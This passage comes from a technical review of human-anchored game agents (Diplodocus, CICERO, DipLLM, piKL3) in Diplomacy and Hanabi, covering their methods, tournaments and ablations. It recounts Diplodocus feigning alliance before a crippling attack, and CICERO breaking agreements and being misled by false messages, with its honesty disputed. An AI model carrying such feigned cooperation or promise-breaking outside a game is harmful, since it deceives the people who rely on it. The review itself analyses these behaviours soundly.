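| Cost of the worse move | Single type, λ = 0.03 | Half λ = 0.1, half λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0.005% | 2.4% |

The mixture makes the small mistake slightly less likely and the serious one about 500 times as likely.

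In two-player zero-sum games, the players' policies in this version also converge to an equilibrium, in which each type maximizes its expected payoff minus its penalty without knowing the opponent's type. As with piKL, there is no comparable guarantee for seven players.

### What the agent assumes and what it plays

In an anonymous game, people do not know that one of their opponents pursues reward unusually well. DiL-piKL models this by drawing the λ for the agent's own simulated player from the same list as everyone else's, so the simulated opponents respond to it as an ordinary player. The agent then chooses its real orders with a low λ from that list.

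The designer therefore sets two values of λ, one for the population and one for the agent's own play. The two-convention game, in which 80% of people choose right, shows what happens when these values are extreme.

| λ of the population | λ the agent plays | Resulting policy | Agent chooses right | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Very large | Imitation | 80% | 0.68 |
| Very large | Very small | Best response to imitation | 100% | 0.80 |
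| Very small | Very small | Equilibrium | 100% or 0% | 0.80 or 0.20 |

With one λ for everybody, piKL could move only between imitation and equilibrium. DiL-piKL can also move toward a best response.

A mixed population can remove the bad equilibrium in this game. Suppose half of the players have λ = 1 and half have λ = 0.1. Those with λ = 1 still choose right at least 59% of the time, so the population as a whole does so at least 30% of the time. That is enough to make the other half shift back toward right. In the only equilibrium left, the population chooses right about 95% of the time.

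A pure best response to imitation would also choose right, but it expects opponents to make all the imitation policy's mistakes, including those that people would avoid. Suppose the imitation policy leaves a certain supply center undefended 15% of the time, which lowers the defender's expected score by 0.1. Attacking the center gains 0.10 if it is undefended and loses 0.01 if it is defended. Against the imitation policy, the attack gains 0.0065 on average. But a population of players split evenly between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 leaves the center undefended only 3% of the time, so the attack loses about 0.0066 on average against them. Bakhtin and colleagues say their agent succeeded partly because its model accounts for people being less likely than the imitation policy to play very bad moves.

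### Self-play with a fixed human anchor

The training method, *RL-DiL-piKL*, follows that of DORA, which Bakhtin and colleagues had trained from scratch in 2021. The main change is that DiL-piKL replaces regret matching as the search algorithm. Training works as follows:

1. The policy and value networks start as copies of networks trained on about 46,000 human games. Another copy of the imitation policy becomes the anchor and never changes.
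2. On each turn of a self-play game, the policy network proposes up to 50 candidate actions per player. DiL-piKL then runs for 256 rounds, using the value network to estimate the results.
3. The players choose their actions with a λ drawn at random from the list, with some extra randomness for exploration.
4. The value network learns to predict the average value of the positions that the search expects to follow. The policy network learns to predict the search policy of a randomly drawn type.
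5. The updated networks take part in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

Choosing λ at random keeps the training varied. Players with a high λ mostly make human moves, while those with a low λ look for stronger ones. The policy network learns to propose both kinds, and the value network trains on the resulting positions. This variety let the researchers drop DORA's separate search for new actions.

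The fixed anchor counteracts the drift that affected earlier agents such as HumanDNVI, because each copy is penalized for dropping a human habit even if all the others drop it too.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. The names refer only to training, since both versions use the same search settings when they play. The search models every player's λ as equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Each version chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, so the penalty has little direct influence on them.

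On the first turn, the agent instead assumes types of about 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 and plays with λ = 0.01. These settings make its openings more varied and more like those of human players.

### Why the value function matters

Diplodocus searches only one turn ahead, so it depends on its value network to evaluate what happens later. piKL-HedgeBot's value network estimated results as if the players would keep making the imitation policy's mistakes. Those estimates are misleading in positions that a player can hold only with accurate orders.

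Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of *stalemate lines*, in which a chain of units can hold off every attack if the defender gives the right orders each turn. If a line has to hold for eight turns, a player who makes a fatal mistake on 10% of turns will hold it 43% of the time, while one who does so on 1% of turns will hold it 92% of the time. An agent that expects the higher error rate will undervalue its own line and waste units attacking someone else's.

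In RL-DiL-piKL, the value network learns from games in which the players still act fairly human but blunder less. An experiment suggests that this training was essential. When the researchers gave DiL-piKL networks trained only on human games and tested it against a pool of other agents, it did little or no better than plain hedge with the same networks. With networks trained by RL-DiL-piKL, replacing hedge with DiL-piKL during play raised the score considerably.

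### Games against other agents

The pool for the main comparison had eight agents, all of which used human data. One played a best response to the imitation policy on each turn, two used regret matching, and five used DiL-piKL. The researchers tested each agent by adding it to the pool, filling all seven seats at random and running 1,000 games that included it.

BRBot, one of the agents tested, shows how well an agent does if it assumes every other player follows an imitation policy. It was trained like Diplodocus, except that in each game one player ignored the human penalty (λ = 0) while the other six followed the anchor almost exactly.

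| Agent | Average score against the pool |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | 20% |
| BRBot | 18% |
| DNVI | 15% |
| HedgeBot | 14% |
| DORA | 13% |
| FPPI-2 | 9% |
| SearchBot | 7% |
| Imitation policy of Anthony and colleagues | 6% |

Each score has a standard error of one percentage point, so Diplodocus's lead is far too large to be luck. The last three agents used their original published networks, which may partly explain their low scores. The researchers trained all the others, including DNVI-NPU, the best of the earlier methods, with the same network design.

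The pool may have favored Diplodocus, though. Five of its eight members chose their moves with DiL-piKL, so Diplodocus's model of its opponents matched them unusually well. Games with people are a more independent test.

### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy mailing lists and webdiplomacy.net, ranging from beginners to experts. Diplodocus-High, Diplodocus-Low, BRBot and DORA each played 50 games, for a total of 200. Every game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The people knew one opponent was a program but not which one. To discourage collusion, the organizers paid them by the hour, which may also have reduced their incentive to win.

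Players had five minutes per turn. To keep games to a few hours, the rules gave each game a 20% chance of ending at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912 and a 40% chance each year from 1913 on. The players knew these odds, and the agents had trained with them.

The table shows the six highest-rated participants and DORA. The ranking covers the 39 people and four agents who played at least five games, and the ± figures are one standard error.

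| Rank | Participant | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The Elo ratings correct for opponents' strength and for the country each participant played. According to the fitted ratings, a participant playing France had an expected score about 1.8 times that of an equally skilled participant playing England.

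The two Diplodocus agents also had the highest average scores of all 48 participants who played more than two games. Two people scored higher, but one played only two games, averaging 35%, and the other played only one, scoring 29%. The three experts who reviewed the tournament games each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest.

The scores in each game add up to 100%, so the agents' results imply that the people averaged about 13% per game. Diplodocus-High averaged roughly twice that. Its average was about three standard errors above an equal share of 14.3%, so it was very probably better than the typical player in these games.

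The evidence is much weaker for comparisons near the top of the table. Diplodocus-High finished four points ahead of BRBot, but the standard error of that difference is almost six points. Its lead over the best-ranked human is even less certain. Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament does not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly separate it from BRBot. They conclude that it plays at least as well as the experts in this group. The larger gap between Diplodocus and BRBot in the agent pool makes a real difference between them more likely.

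The contractor who ran the tournament also mistakenly ended too many of about the first 80 games between the game years 1909 and 1911, until the researchers noticed and corrected the error. It affected every player in those games, but it meant that the odds of a game ending in a given year differed from those in the agents' training. It is unclear whether this helped or hurt the agents.

DORA scored half as much as Diplodocus-High, a gap of nearly three standard errors. DORA learned without human games, so the comparison shows the combined benefit of human data and the new training method. DNVI-NPU also learned from human games, so comparing against it would have tested the penalty better, but it was not in the tournament.

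### Did Diplodocus keep playing like a human?

During training, the researchers measured an agent's strength by its score against six copies of HedgeBot. They measured its human likeness by the top-1 accuracy of its policy network on about 630 games that the imitation policy had not trained on.

Diplodocus-High became much stronger while its prediction accuracy remained high. DORA and DNVI did far worse on both measures. This is good evidence that the fixed anchor prevented most of the drift seen in earlier agents.

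However, the researchers measured the accuracy of the policy network without search. In Diplodocus-High, that network had learned to predict players with λ = 0.01 or 0.1, while the agent itself chooses nearly all its orders with λ = 0.0001. The result shows that the agent's model of other players stayed humanlike, though its own moves could be much less so.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of stories about surprising behavior by AI systems, includes the recollections of Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Meta's later agent CICERO. He describes how Diplodocus, playing Germany, built mainly fleets early in the game and concentrated on Scandinavia. Germany traditionally relies on armies, and fleets do little to protect its border with France. By his account, the plan worked because most French players saw a naval Germany as no threat and left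 it alone.

In another game, Diplodocus abandoned all of England, which left it unable to build new units. It later recaptured its home territory and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra also recalls a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centers. It then repeatedly gave his units support that had no tactical use but looked like an offer of alliance. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

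Zijlstra changed his own play as a result. When under attack, he now heads for easily defended regions such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of prioritizing his home centers. He suspects Diplodocus's full German opening would raise his average score, but he still avoids it because he dislikes the risk of ruining a game he would otherwise do well in.

Dharna and colleagues explain this as a difference in attitudes to risk. Diplodocus maximizes its average score, while experienced people often keep a margin of safety. For example, an agent that maximizes its average will prefer an even chance of scoring 40% or nothing to a certain 15%, but many people would take the 15%. We can't tell from a few remembered games how often Diplodocus played this way, but they do show that an agent anchored to human play can find plans that seem strange to experts.

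### Later no-press agents

Researchers have since tried to replace the specialized networks with language models. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to choose orders one unit at a time. Each prompt includes the orders already chosen for the player's other units, so the model never has to consider every combination of orders at once.

The training data come from games played by DipNet. piKL-hedge estimates the value of each action, using DipNet as the human anchor, and the model learns to favor actions with high values in the search. During play, the model normally uses neither search nor a penalty, so the anchor influences it only through training.

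In a pool of five agents, all playing without search, DipLLM averaged 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for CICERO, 6.6% for DNVI and 5.7% for DORA. CICERO was built for full-press Diplomacy but can also play without messages. DipLLM's developers claim that it needed only 1.5% of CICERO's training data, but they had to estimate CICERO's figure from its hardware use.

The comparison without search puts CICERO at a disadvantage, since it normally searches before it moves. The researchers therefore also tested DipLLM against six copies of CICERO that did search, and report that DipLLM still won more than one seventh of its games. In a separate, less favorable experiment in the appendix, DipLLM without search won 13.1% of its games against CICERO, slightly below one seventh, and DipLLM with ten rounds of search won 15.6%. Its average score rose from 16.7% to 20.2%, so search during play still helped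 an agent that had already learned from search results.

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that uses no human Diplomacy games. It prompts a general language model to judge the other players' intentions, set goals and choose orders. The agent improves by playing against itself and storing its experiences in a memory, which it consults when a similar position comes up. Guan and colleagues report that it outperformed CICERO.

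This does not make Richelieu comparable to DORA, because a general language model has already learned a great deal about people, and perhaps about Diplomacy, from human text. Richelieu's strength is also uncertain. The DipLLM paper left its own prompted agent, built with Richelieu's techniques, out of the main comparison because it was so weak. That agent may have used a less capable language model than Richelieu did or lacked some of Richelieu's accumulated memory.

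DipLLM did not play against Diplodocus or people in the published tests, so its lead over CICERO does not show that it would beat Diplodocus or match its result in a tournament with people. Its scores against DORA and DNVI also do not show how well it would play against people.

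## How does CICERO connect what it says to what it plans?

Diplodocus played without messages. In full-press Diplomacy, an agent must also propose plans that others will accept and give orders that fit what it has told them. A language model trained on human games can write plausible messages, but they may have little to do with the orders that a separate planner chooses. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented CICERO, an agent Meta built to address this problem.

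CICERO writes each message to fit a pair of planned actions, one for itself and one for the recipient, called the message's *intent*. Messages also affect the plan, because CICERO's anchor policy predicts orders from both the conversation and the board. The training data came from 125,261 games on webdiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included messages, about 12.9 million in all.

### One turn, step by step

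In one of the paper's examples, England has suggested that it and France both move into the English Channel, so that neither gets in. France replies that it needs to move to the Mid-Atlantic Ocean to protect itself against Italy. If CICERO is playing England, it proceeds as follows:

1. The anchor policy predicts every player's orders from the board, the recent orders and CICERO's conversations.
2. piKL refines these predictions by shifting probability toward actions that would benefit the player who takes them.
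3. CICERO picks the action with the best expected result against the refined predictions, with a small bonus for actions that fit the conversation. Here it decides to move its fleet from London to the North Sea.
4. It forms an intent from this action and a plausible one for France, the move to the Mid-Atlantic.
5. The language model writes candidate messages that fit the intent, such as "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."
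6. Filters remove bad candidates, and CICERO sends one of the rest.
7. CICERO plans again whenever it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it enters its latest planned action.

Another player's reply can change CICERO's plan considerably. In another example, CICERO plays France and has asked England to end their long fight. If England agrees to leave the English Channel provided that CICERO's fleet backs off, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat. It withdraws the fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust CICERO, CICERO predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, so it keeps its armies in place and attacks Edinburgh. In a third version, England agrees only if CICERO also pulls its armies out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies in place, because moving them out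 would make it too vulnerable.

### Planning around private conversations

Diplodocus computed all seven players' policies together, which doesn't work well when players talk in private. If CICERO, as Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria, the planner shouldn't model France as reacting to a conversation that France never saw. The other players also make agreements that CICERO can't see.

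CICERO therefore makes a separate prediction for each opponent. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. CICERO runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL between itself and the opponent, with an anchor based on their conversation. A faster policy that ignores messages supplies the actions of the other five players. CICERO and the opponent can each choose from up to 35 candidate actions, which come partly from the anchor and partly from the faster policy.

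The search draws λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. CICERO raises these values when the result is especially uncertain, because people seem less sensitive to small differences in expected score in those positions. It also makes them ten times as high on the first turn, when Diplodocus uses higher values too.

Predicting each opponent's move separately misses agreements between them. Suppose France will move to either Ruhr or Munich, and Germany has secretly agreed to support whichever move France makes. If CICERO separately predicts a 50-50 choice for each country, it will expect Germany's support to match France's move only half the time.

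To correct this, CICERO samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions and reweights them. Each combination's weight is the probability the faster policy gives it, divided by the probability it would have if the players chose independently. If that policy gives a 90% probability that France and Germany match, each matching combination has a probability of 45% instead of 25%, and so a weight of 1.8. Each mismatch has a weight of 0.2. After reweighting, CICERO's predicted probability of a match is 90%.

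### How CICERO chooses its action

CICERO plays the action aᵢ that maximizes

uᵢ(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ · log τᵢ(aᵢ), with λ = 0.003

The first term is CICERO's expected score if it plays aᵢ and the other players follow their predicted policies, π₋ᵢ. In the second term, τᵢ(aᵢ) is the probability the anchor assigns to aᵢ after this conversation. Its logarithm is never positive, so the term is a penalty that grows as a human becomes less likely to choose the action.

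The same action has the highest probability under piKL's single-decision formula. CICERO always plays that action instead of drawing one at random, so its messages and orders don't follow different random draws.

With λ at 0.003, the conversation has only a modest direct influence on the choice. If one action is ten times as likely as another under the anchor, its advantage is 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.007, so CICERO chooses the less likely action if it raises the expected score by more than 0.7 percentage points. If the ratio is 100, the threshold is 1.4 points. The conversation can therefore decide between actions of nearly equal value, but CICERO will still break an agreement when another action has a clearly higher expected score.

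The expected scores come from a value function trained through self-play. The training games had no messages because simulating conversations in millions of games would have taken too much computation. Instead, the researchers anchored the self-play to an imitation policy that predicts all seven players' orders jointly. This policy learned from human games in which allies had often talked before giving matching orders, so it reflects some of the effect of those conversations.

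Brown and colleagues compared this value function with one trained by Diplodocus's method, which treats the players' choices as independent. An agent did better with the new value function among six imitators that coordinated their orders, scoring 55% compared with 47% with the old one. It did worse in a mixed group of agents that acted independently, scoring 22% compared with 26%.

### Why imitation alone is easy to mislead

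The anchor has to account for the conversation because people in the same board position act differently depending on what they have said to each other. Suppose an Austrian army could support an Italian attack. A person playing Austria will usually give that support after just promising it, but seldom after trading insults with Italy. An anchor that ignored messages would predict something in between, and CICERO would often plan for the wrong case.

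However, an imitation policy learns only which messages and orders tend to occur together. Brown and colleagues show a position in which the imitation policy gives England a 94% probability of convoying an army to Norway, a natural continuation of its opening. Russia, which would much prefer that army in Belgium, then writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England never agreed to this, but the policy now gives the convoy to Belgium a probability of 85%.

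In human games, people rarely send such a message unless they have made an agreement. The agreement causes both the thanks and the convoy, but the imitation policy predicts the convoy from the thanks. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a player persuades an imitator to leave Paris by saying they are glad the two agreed on it.

Planning helps because a message doesn't change how good a move is on the board. Suppose the anchor now gives Belgium 85% and Norway 10%, but Norway's expected score is two percentage points higher. Belgium's advantage from the anchor is 0.003 × log 8.5, or about 0.6 points. This is less than Norway's two-point advantage in expected score, so CICERO still goes to Norway.

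CICERO handles possible lies by other players in a similar way. It uses piKL to predict what the sender will do, based on what people usually do after such a message and what the sender would gain by doing something else, without classifying the message as true or false. If a neighbor promises peace but could gain by attacking, the prediction will include some chance of an attack.

Brown and colleagues claim that planning eliminates the imitator's weakness, but they support this with examples and don't measure how often people could still mislead the full agent. The correction also depends on the value function. If it underestimates the harm of leaving Paris, a false message about an agreement may still lead the agent to leave.

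### How the language model learned to follow a plan

The human games record players' messages and orders but not their intents, so the researchers had to infer the intents. Using the orders that the two players gave at the end of the turn would have taught the model to pair friendly messages with hostile plans whenever a player promised support and then attacked, even if the player was sincere and changed their mind later in the turn.

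The researchers trained a separate model to infer the planned orders from the conversation. They first removed the 5% of turns in which a player was most likely to have lied. To find these turns, they used a language model to estimate how likely another player was to respond with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn."

To label a message, the researchers gave the inference model the conversation only up to that point and added a line from each player saying they had entered the orders. The model then predicted what the two players would do if the message had settled the discussion. The researchers tested the labels on 194 messages they had matched with orders by hand. For example, a question about moving from Munich to Burgundy should produce an intent that contains that move.

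| Method | Intents that contained the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% |
| Starting from a model trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| Adding lines that confirm an agreement | 93% |
| Removing probable lies | 97% |

CICERO's language model has 2.7 billion parameters and first learned from internet text. It then learned to predict each human message from the board, the conversation, the inferred intent and other details, including the sender's rating. During play, CICERO's planner supplies the intent, and CICERO always sets the rating to the highest category so that its messages resemble those of strong players.

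The intent uses the action that CICERO plans to take. This favors honest messages, although researchers dispute how honest the agent is overall. For the recipient, CICERO considers only actions that are at least one tenth as likely as the recipient's most likely one. If Austria's most likely action has a probability of 40%, any other must have at least 4%. An action must pass this test under both piKL's prediction and a model of what people propose in such conversations. The test rules out suggestions that would help CICERO but that no sensible partner would accept. CICERO then proposes the remaining action that would help it most.

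### The filters

The language model can still write nonsense, contradict its intent or reveal too much. CICERO therefore checks every candidate message with several filters.

CICERO uses a set of 16 classifiers to detect nonsense. The researchers trained them to tell human messages from faulty ones, which they made by swapping place names, deleting earlier parts of the conversation or having a weaker model fill in missing words. Some classifiers specialize in errors of counting or negation. CICERO rejects a message if any classifier's score exceeds its threshold. In a test on 362 messages that experts had rated, the set caught 83% of the nonsense. In the games with people, it rejected 53% of the messages it checked.

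In the researchers' test, this strict filter reduced the median length of messages with at least 30 characters by only 1.7%, which suggests that it did not remove everything except bland messages like "ok."

Another filter checks that a message fits the intent. It estimates how likely CICERO's planned action would seem before and after the message, and rejects the message if that probability falls by more than a small threshold. Experts found 20 mismatches among 1,013 messages from earlier games. The filter caught 13 of them (65%) but also rejected 24% of the other messages, or about 18 acceptable messages for each mismatch caught. These false rejections matter little when the model can write a replacement.

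The *value-based filter* rejects messages that are likely to lose CICERO points. Suppose CICERO plans to attack Munich and drafts a message telling Germany so. The filter adds the draft to the conversation, updates the anchor and uses piKL to predict Germany's response. Germany would probably defend Munich, which makes the planned attack worth less, so the draft gets a low score. A message about cooperation elsewhere would score higher.

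CICERO scores eight candidates this way. If the highest and lowest differ by at least 0.7 percentage points of expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, it drops the worst three and picks one of the others at random. The researchers set these limits so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. They mainly wanted to prevent serious mistakes without restricting the conversation too much, so they didn't have CICERO always send the top-scoring message. In a test with 127 situations, experts who had a preference chose the accepted message over the rejected one 62% of the time.

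Simpler rules block insults, exact repeats, strings of very short messages, and references to things CICERO knows nothing about, such as a previous game or a player's time zone. These rules rejected about 15% of a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages. Most of those were too short, and only about 0.3% contained offensive or rude language.

### How good were the messages?

To test the effect of intents, two expert players rated messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations. *Perplexity*, in the last column, measures how well each version predicts messages from real games. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each step, so lower is better.

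| Version | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| With the board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| With the board and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Intents mainly helped messages fit the plan, which was their purpose. The number that fit the plan rose from 105 to 117 out of 126, while the number that fit the board rose only from 106 to 110. The experts who judged the messages were co-authors of the paper, but they didn't know which version had written each one. They had chosen the situations for being interesting, so ordinary messages may have a different error rate.

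In USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation agents, criticizes CICERO because experts found about 10% of its messages inconsistent with the plan or the board. The experts rated messages before filtering, so the rate among messages CICERO sent was probably lower. Some errors still got through, as when CICERO asked Italy to move to Venice in a test game and later objected to the move.

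### The league result

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 anonymous games in a webdiplomacy.net league. The researchers didn't tell its 82 opponents in advance that they were playing against a program. The games ended after game year 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring. CICERO sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 per game.

CICERO's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so any player who averages more than 25% will have more than double the average of the other six. CICERO scored 1.8 times an equal share, which is 14.3%. Diplodocus's average over 50 games had a standard error of four percentage points. If CICERO's results varied about as much, its average was more than two standard errors above an equal share.

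CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, placing fourth of 46 in the supplement's list of scores. The three players ahead of it had average scores of 35.1% over 11 games, 30.4% over four and 27.5% over two. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, CICERO came second. Within the league, it also won an eight-game tournament that ranked its 21 participants by their best three games.

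These results put CICERO well above the league's average player, but they don't show that it was better than the best ones. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024) later ran two dozen games between CICERO and people, and reported that it won nearly all of them, including games against top players. This supports the league's evidence of CICERO's strength.

The league allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn, so a person who wanted to talk to all six opponents had about 50 seconds for each. CICERO took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, but it had a separate machine for each conversation and another to update its orders, so it could talk to everyone at once. The format may therefore have given CICERO an advantage in how many conversations it could keep going.

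Short turns also leave less time for detailed plans and awkward questions. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped CICERO's mistakes go unnoticed, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder for it. CICERO judges a conversation only by its effect on the current turn's orders, so it doesn't plan how a message might build trust that helps it several years later in the game. The league result is strong evidence about fast games, but much weaker evidence about games where players have a day or more to negotiate each turn.

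### What did each part contribute?

The league tested the whole system, including the language model, filters, value function and planner. To study the parts, Brown and colleagues ran 280 simulated games for each of several versions. The table shows the score of one agent among six others. The imitators choose their orders and intents by predicting what a person would do.

| Single agent | Among six imitators | Among six CICEROs |
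|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Value function from human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| No intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Sends no messages, and its anchor ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |

Planning and the self-play value function clearly made CICERO stronger, but the evidence on messages is harder to interpret. Sending more messages greatly raised CICERO's score in games with imitators, whether or not the messages were good. In human games, people who exchange many friendly messages usually cooperate, so an imitator becomes more cooperative when it receives a lot of them. Russia exploited the same weakness with its false thanks. The weakness also explains why removing the intents and filters didn't lower the score, since CICERO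 then sent more messages.

Only one comparison isolates the conversation's effect on the anchor. Playing with six imitators, a silent CICERO scored 13.7% when its anchor took incoming messages into account and 10.8% when the anchor ignored them. The difference is a little less than two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Every version in the table planned with a penalty for departing from human play, so the experiments don't show how much that penalty contributed in full-press Diplomacy. The best evidence for it comes from the no-press game.

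The researchers also tested whether negotiation changed CICERO's orders in useful ways. For positions from the league, they compared its final orders with those it would have given before any messages that turn. A support again counts as effective if it changed the result, and as coordinated if the other player made the move it supported.

| Orders from | Effective supports per game | Coordinated supports per game |
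|---|---|---|
| CICERO, before negotiation | 1.10 | 2.08 |
| CICERO, after negotiation | 1.48 | 2.60 |
| Diplodocus-High | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| Human players | 1.72 | 3.51 |

Talking to people made CICERO's plans fit theirs better and increased coordinated supports by 25%. This is direct evidence that conversation informs its planning, though CICERO still coordinated less than the human players did.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the value of messages in 180 games between copies of CICERO. In each game, three copies could communicate and four could not. Copies limited to messages about game actions did best, gaining an estimated 0.2 supply centers over copies that sent random messages from old games. The 95% interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the real effect may be zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centers.

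*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests general language models on the game, cites this work as evidence that CICERO owes its success mainly to strategy. That is plausible, but the simulations above used copies of CICERO, which are a poor substitute for people. Sending these copies four times as many messages raised the score by only 1.4 points. People may respond much more to a good proposal, or hold a long silence against a player. Gratch asked in 2022 how much of CICERO's success came from its dialogue. This can't be determined from the league, because it didn't include a silent version of CICERO.

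## Do human-regularized agents cooperate well and honestly with people?

An agent can score well and still be a poor partner. People may coordinate well with it but prefer not to play with it again, or they may enjoy working with it before it breaks its promises. The evidence on coordination, people's preferences and promise-keeping comes from different games, and an agent that does well on one of these measures does not always do well on the others.

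### Coordination in Hanabi

Partners in Hanabi share one score, so they have no reason to deceive each other, and a trial with people tests only coordination. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a shared hint token to tell the partner which of their cards have a certain color or number. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a wrong card, and losing all three reduces the score to zero. Conventions matter because hints are scarce and players often use them to convey more than their literal meaning. If one player points out a single red card, the other has to know whether to play it or keep it.

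Hu and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 235,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. They then built an agent called piKL3 in three steps:

1. **Model players of different skill.** Two simulated players use piKL search in 250,000 games, each with a λ drawn from around 1, 2, 5 or 10. A new network learns to imitate these games and takes the λ level as an input. With a copy of itself it scores 21.8 at the highest λ and 22.7 at the lowest, compared with 19.7 for the original imitation policy.
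2. **Train a best response to these models.** An ordinary best response can learn odd actions that happen to make a simulated partner play slightly better but would confuse a person. To discourage this, the training adds 0.1 · log τ(a) to each action's estimated value when it chooses. An action that humans take ten times as often as another therefore gets an advantage of 0.23 points.
3. **Search during play.** The anchor is now the policy from step 2, and λ is 2. If one action is ten times as likely as another under that policy, the other draws level only when its expected score is 4.6 points higher. Search therefore changes little in ordinary positions and mainly prevents disasters in unfamiliar ones.

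The comparison agent was a best response to the original imitation policy, trained without a penalty and used without search. In the first trial, 56 people of mixed ability each played one game with this agent, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The partners were anonymous, and the agents paused before acting so that their speed would not reveal which partners were agents. The table shows the average scores, with standard errors in the first row.

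| Participants | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The first row also includes two newcomers. Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperformed the human experts as a partner for strangers. Its average was 2.6 points higher, but if the games are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 1.9, so it could be chance. Experts did best with other experts, probably because they knew the same conventions. Experts also tend to play on sites other than BoardGameArena, so the agents' training data included few of their games.

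The second trial tested whether piKL3 was a better partner for experts than the plain best response. Each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents and knowing which one they had, and earned 60 cents per point. The experts averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the plain best response. They got a perfect 25 in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the plain best response.

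The paper reports p-values of 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for the perfect games. These match one-sided tests, which count only differences in piKL3's favor. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11, and would still treat repeated games by the same expert as independent. The results suggest, but do not establish, that regularization helped. The researchers did not have the resources to test the three steps separately.

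There is better evidence for the value of human data itself. Hu and colleagues report how well agents score with an imitation policy much like their own. Most agents trained without human data score about 16, while both of the researchers' agents score about 23. The researchers call this comparison unfair because their agents trained on models of the same players that the imitation policy copies.

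### Diplodocus as an ally

In no-press Diplomacy, an agent has to win allies through its orders alone. The three experts who reviewed tournament games blind for Bakhtin and colleagues also judged how well each agent cooperated. Each reviewed 28 games, seven per agent, and no two saw the same games.

| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is most humanlike? | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
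| Which would you like to cooperate with? | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| How well does Diplodocus-High cooperate? | Low | Very well in one game, self-defeating in others | Good |
| How well does Diplodocus-Low cooperate? | Pretty good | Poor | Good |

All three experts chose a Diplodocus agent as a partner, but they disagreed about which one. Expert 1 called Diplodocus-Low's strength "exceptional", while Expert 2 called the agent "very weak" because it kept abandoning its own position for doubtful adventures. Expert 1 would least like to work with Diplodocus-High, the agent Expert 2 preferred.

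The experts reviewed different games, so some of this disagreement may reflect the games rather than the experts' taste. Seven games per agent is also a small sample, and the experts read records of the games rather than playing in them.

Their reasons show that a preferred partner need not be a reliable one. Expert 1 liked Diplodocus-Low partly because a human ally could predict what would make it change sides and exploit that, but also complained that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, so it sometimes abandoned one before either side had gained from it. Expert 3 found the opposite fault in Diplodocus-High, which kept proposing the same alliance to players who had already refused or who were attacking it.

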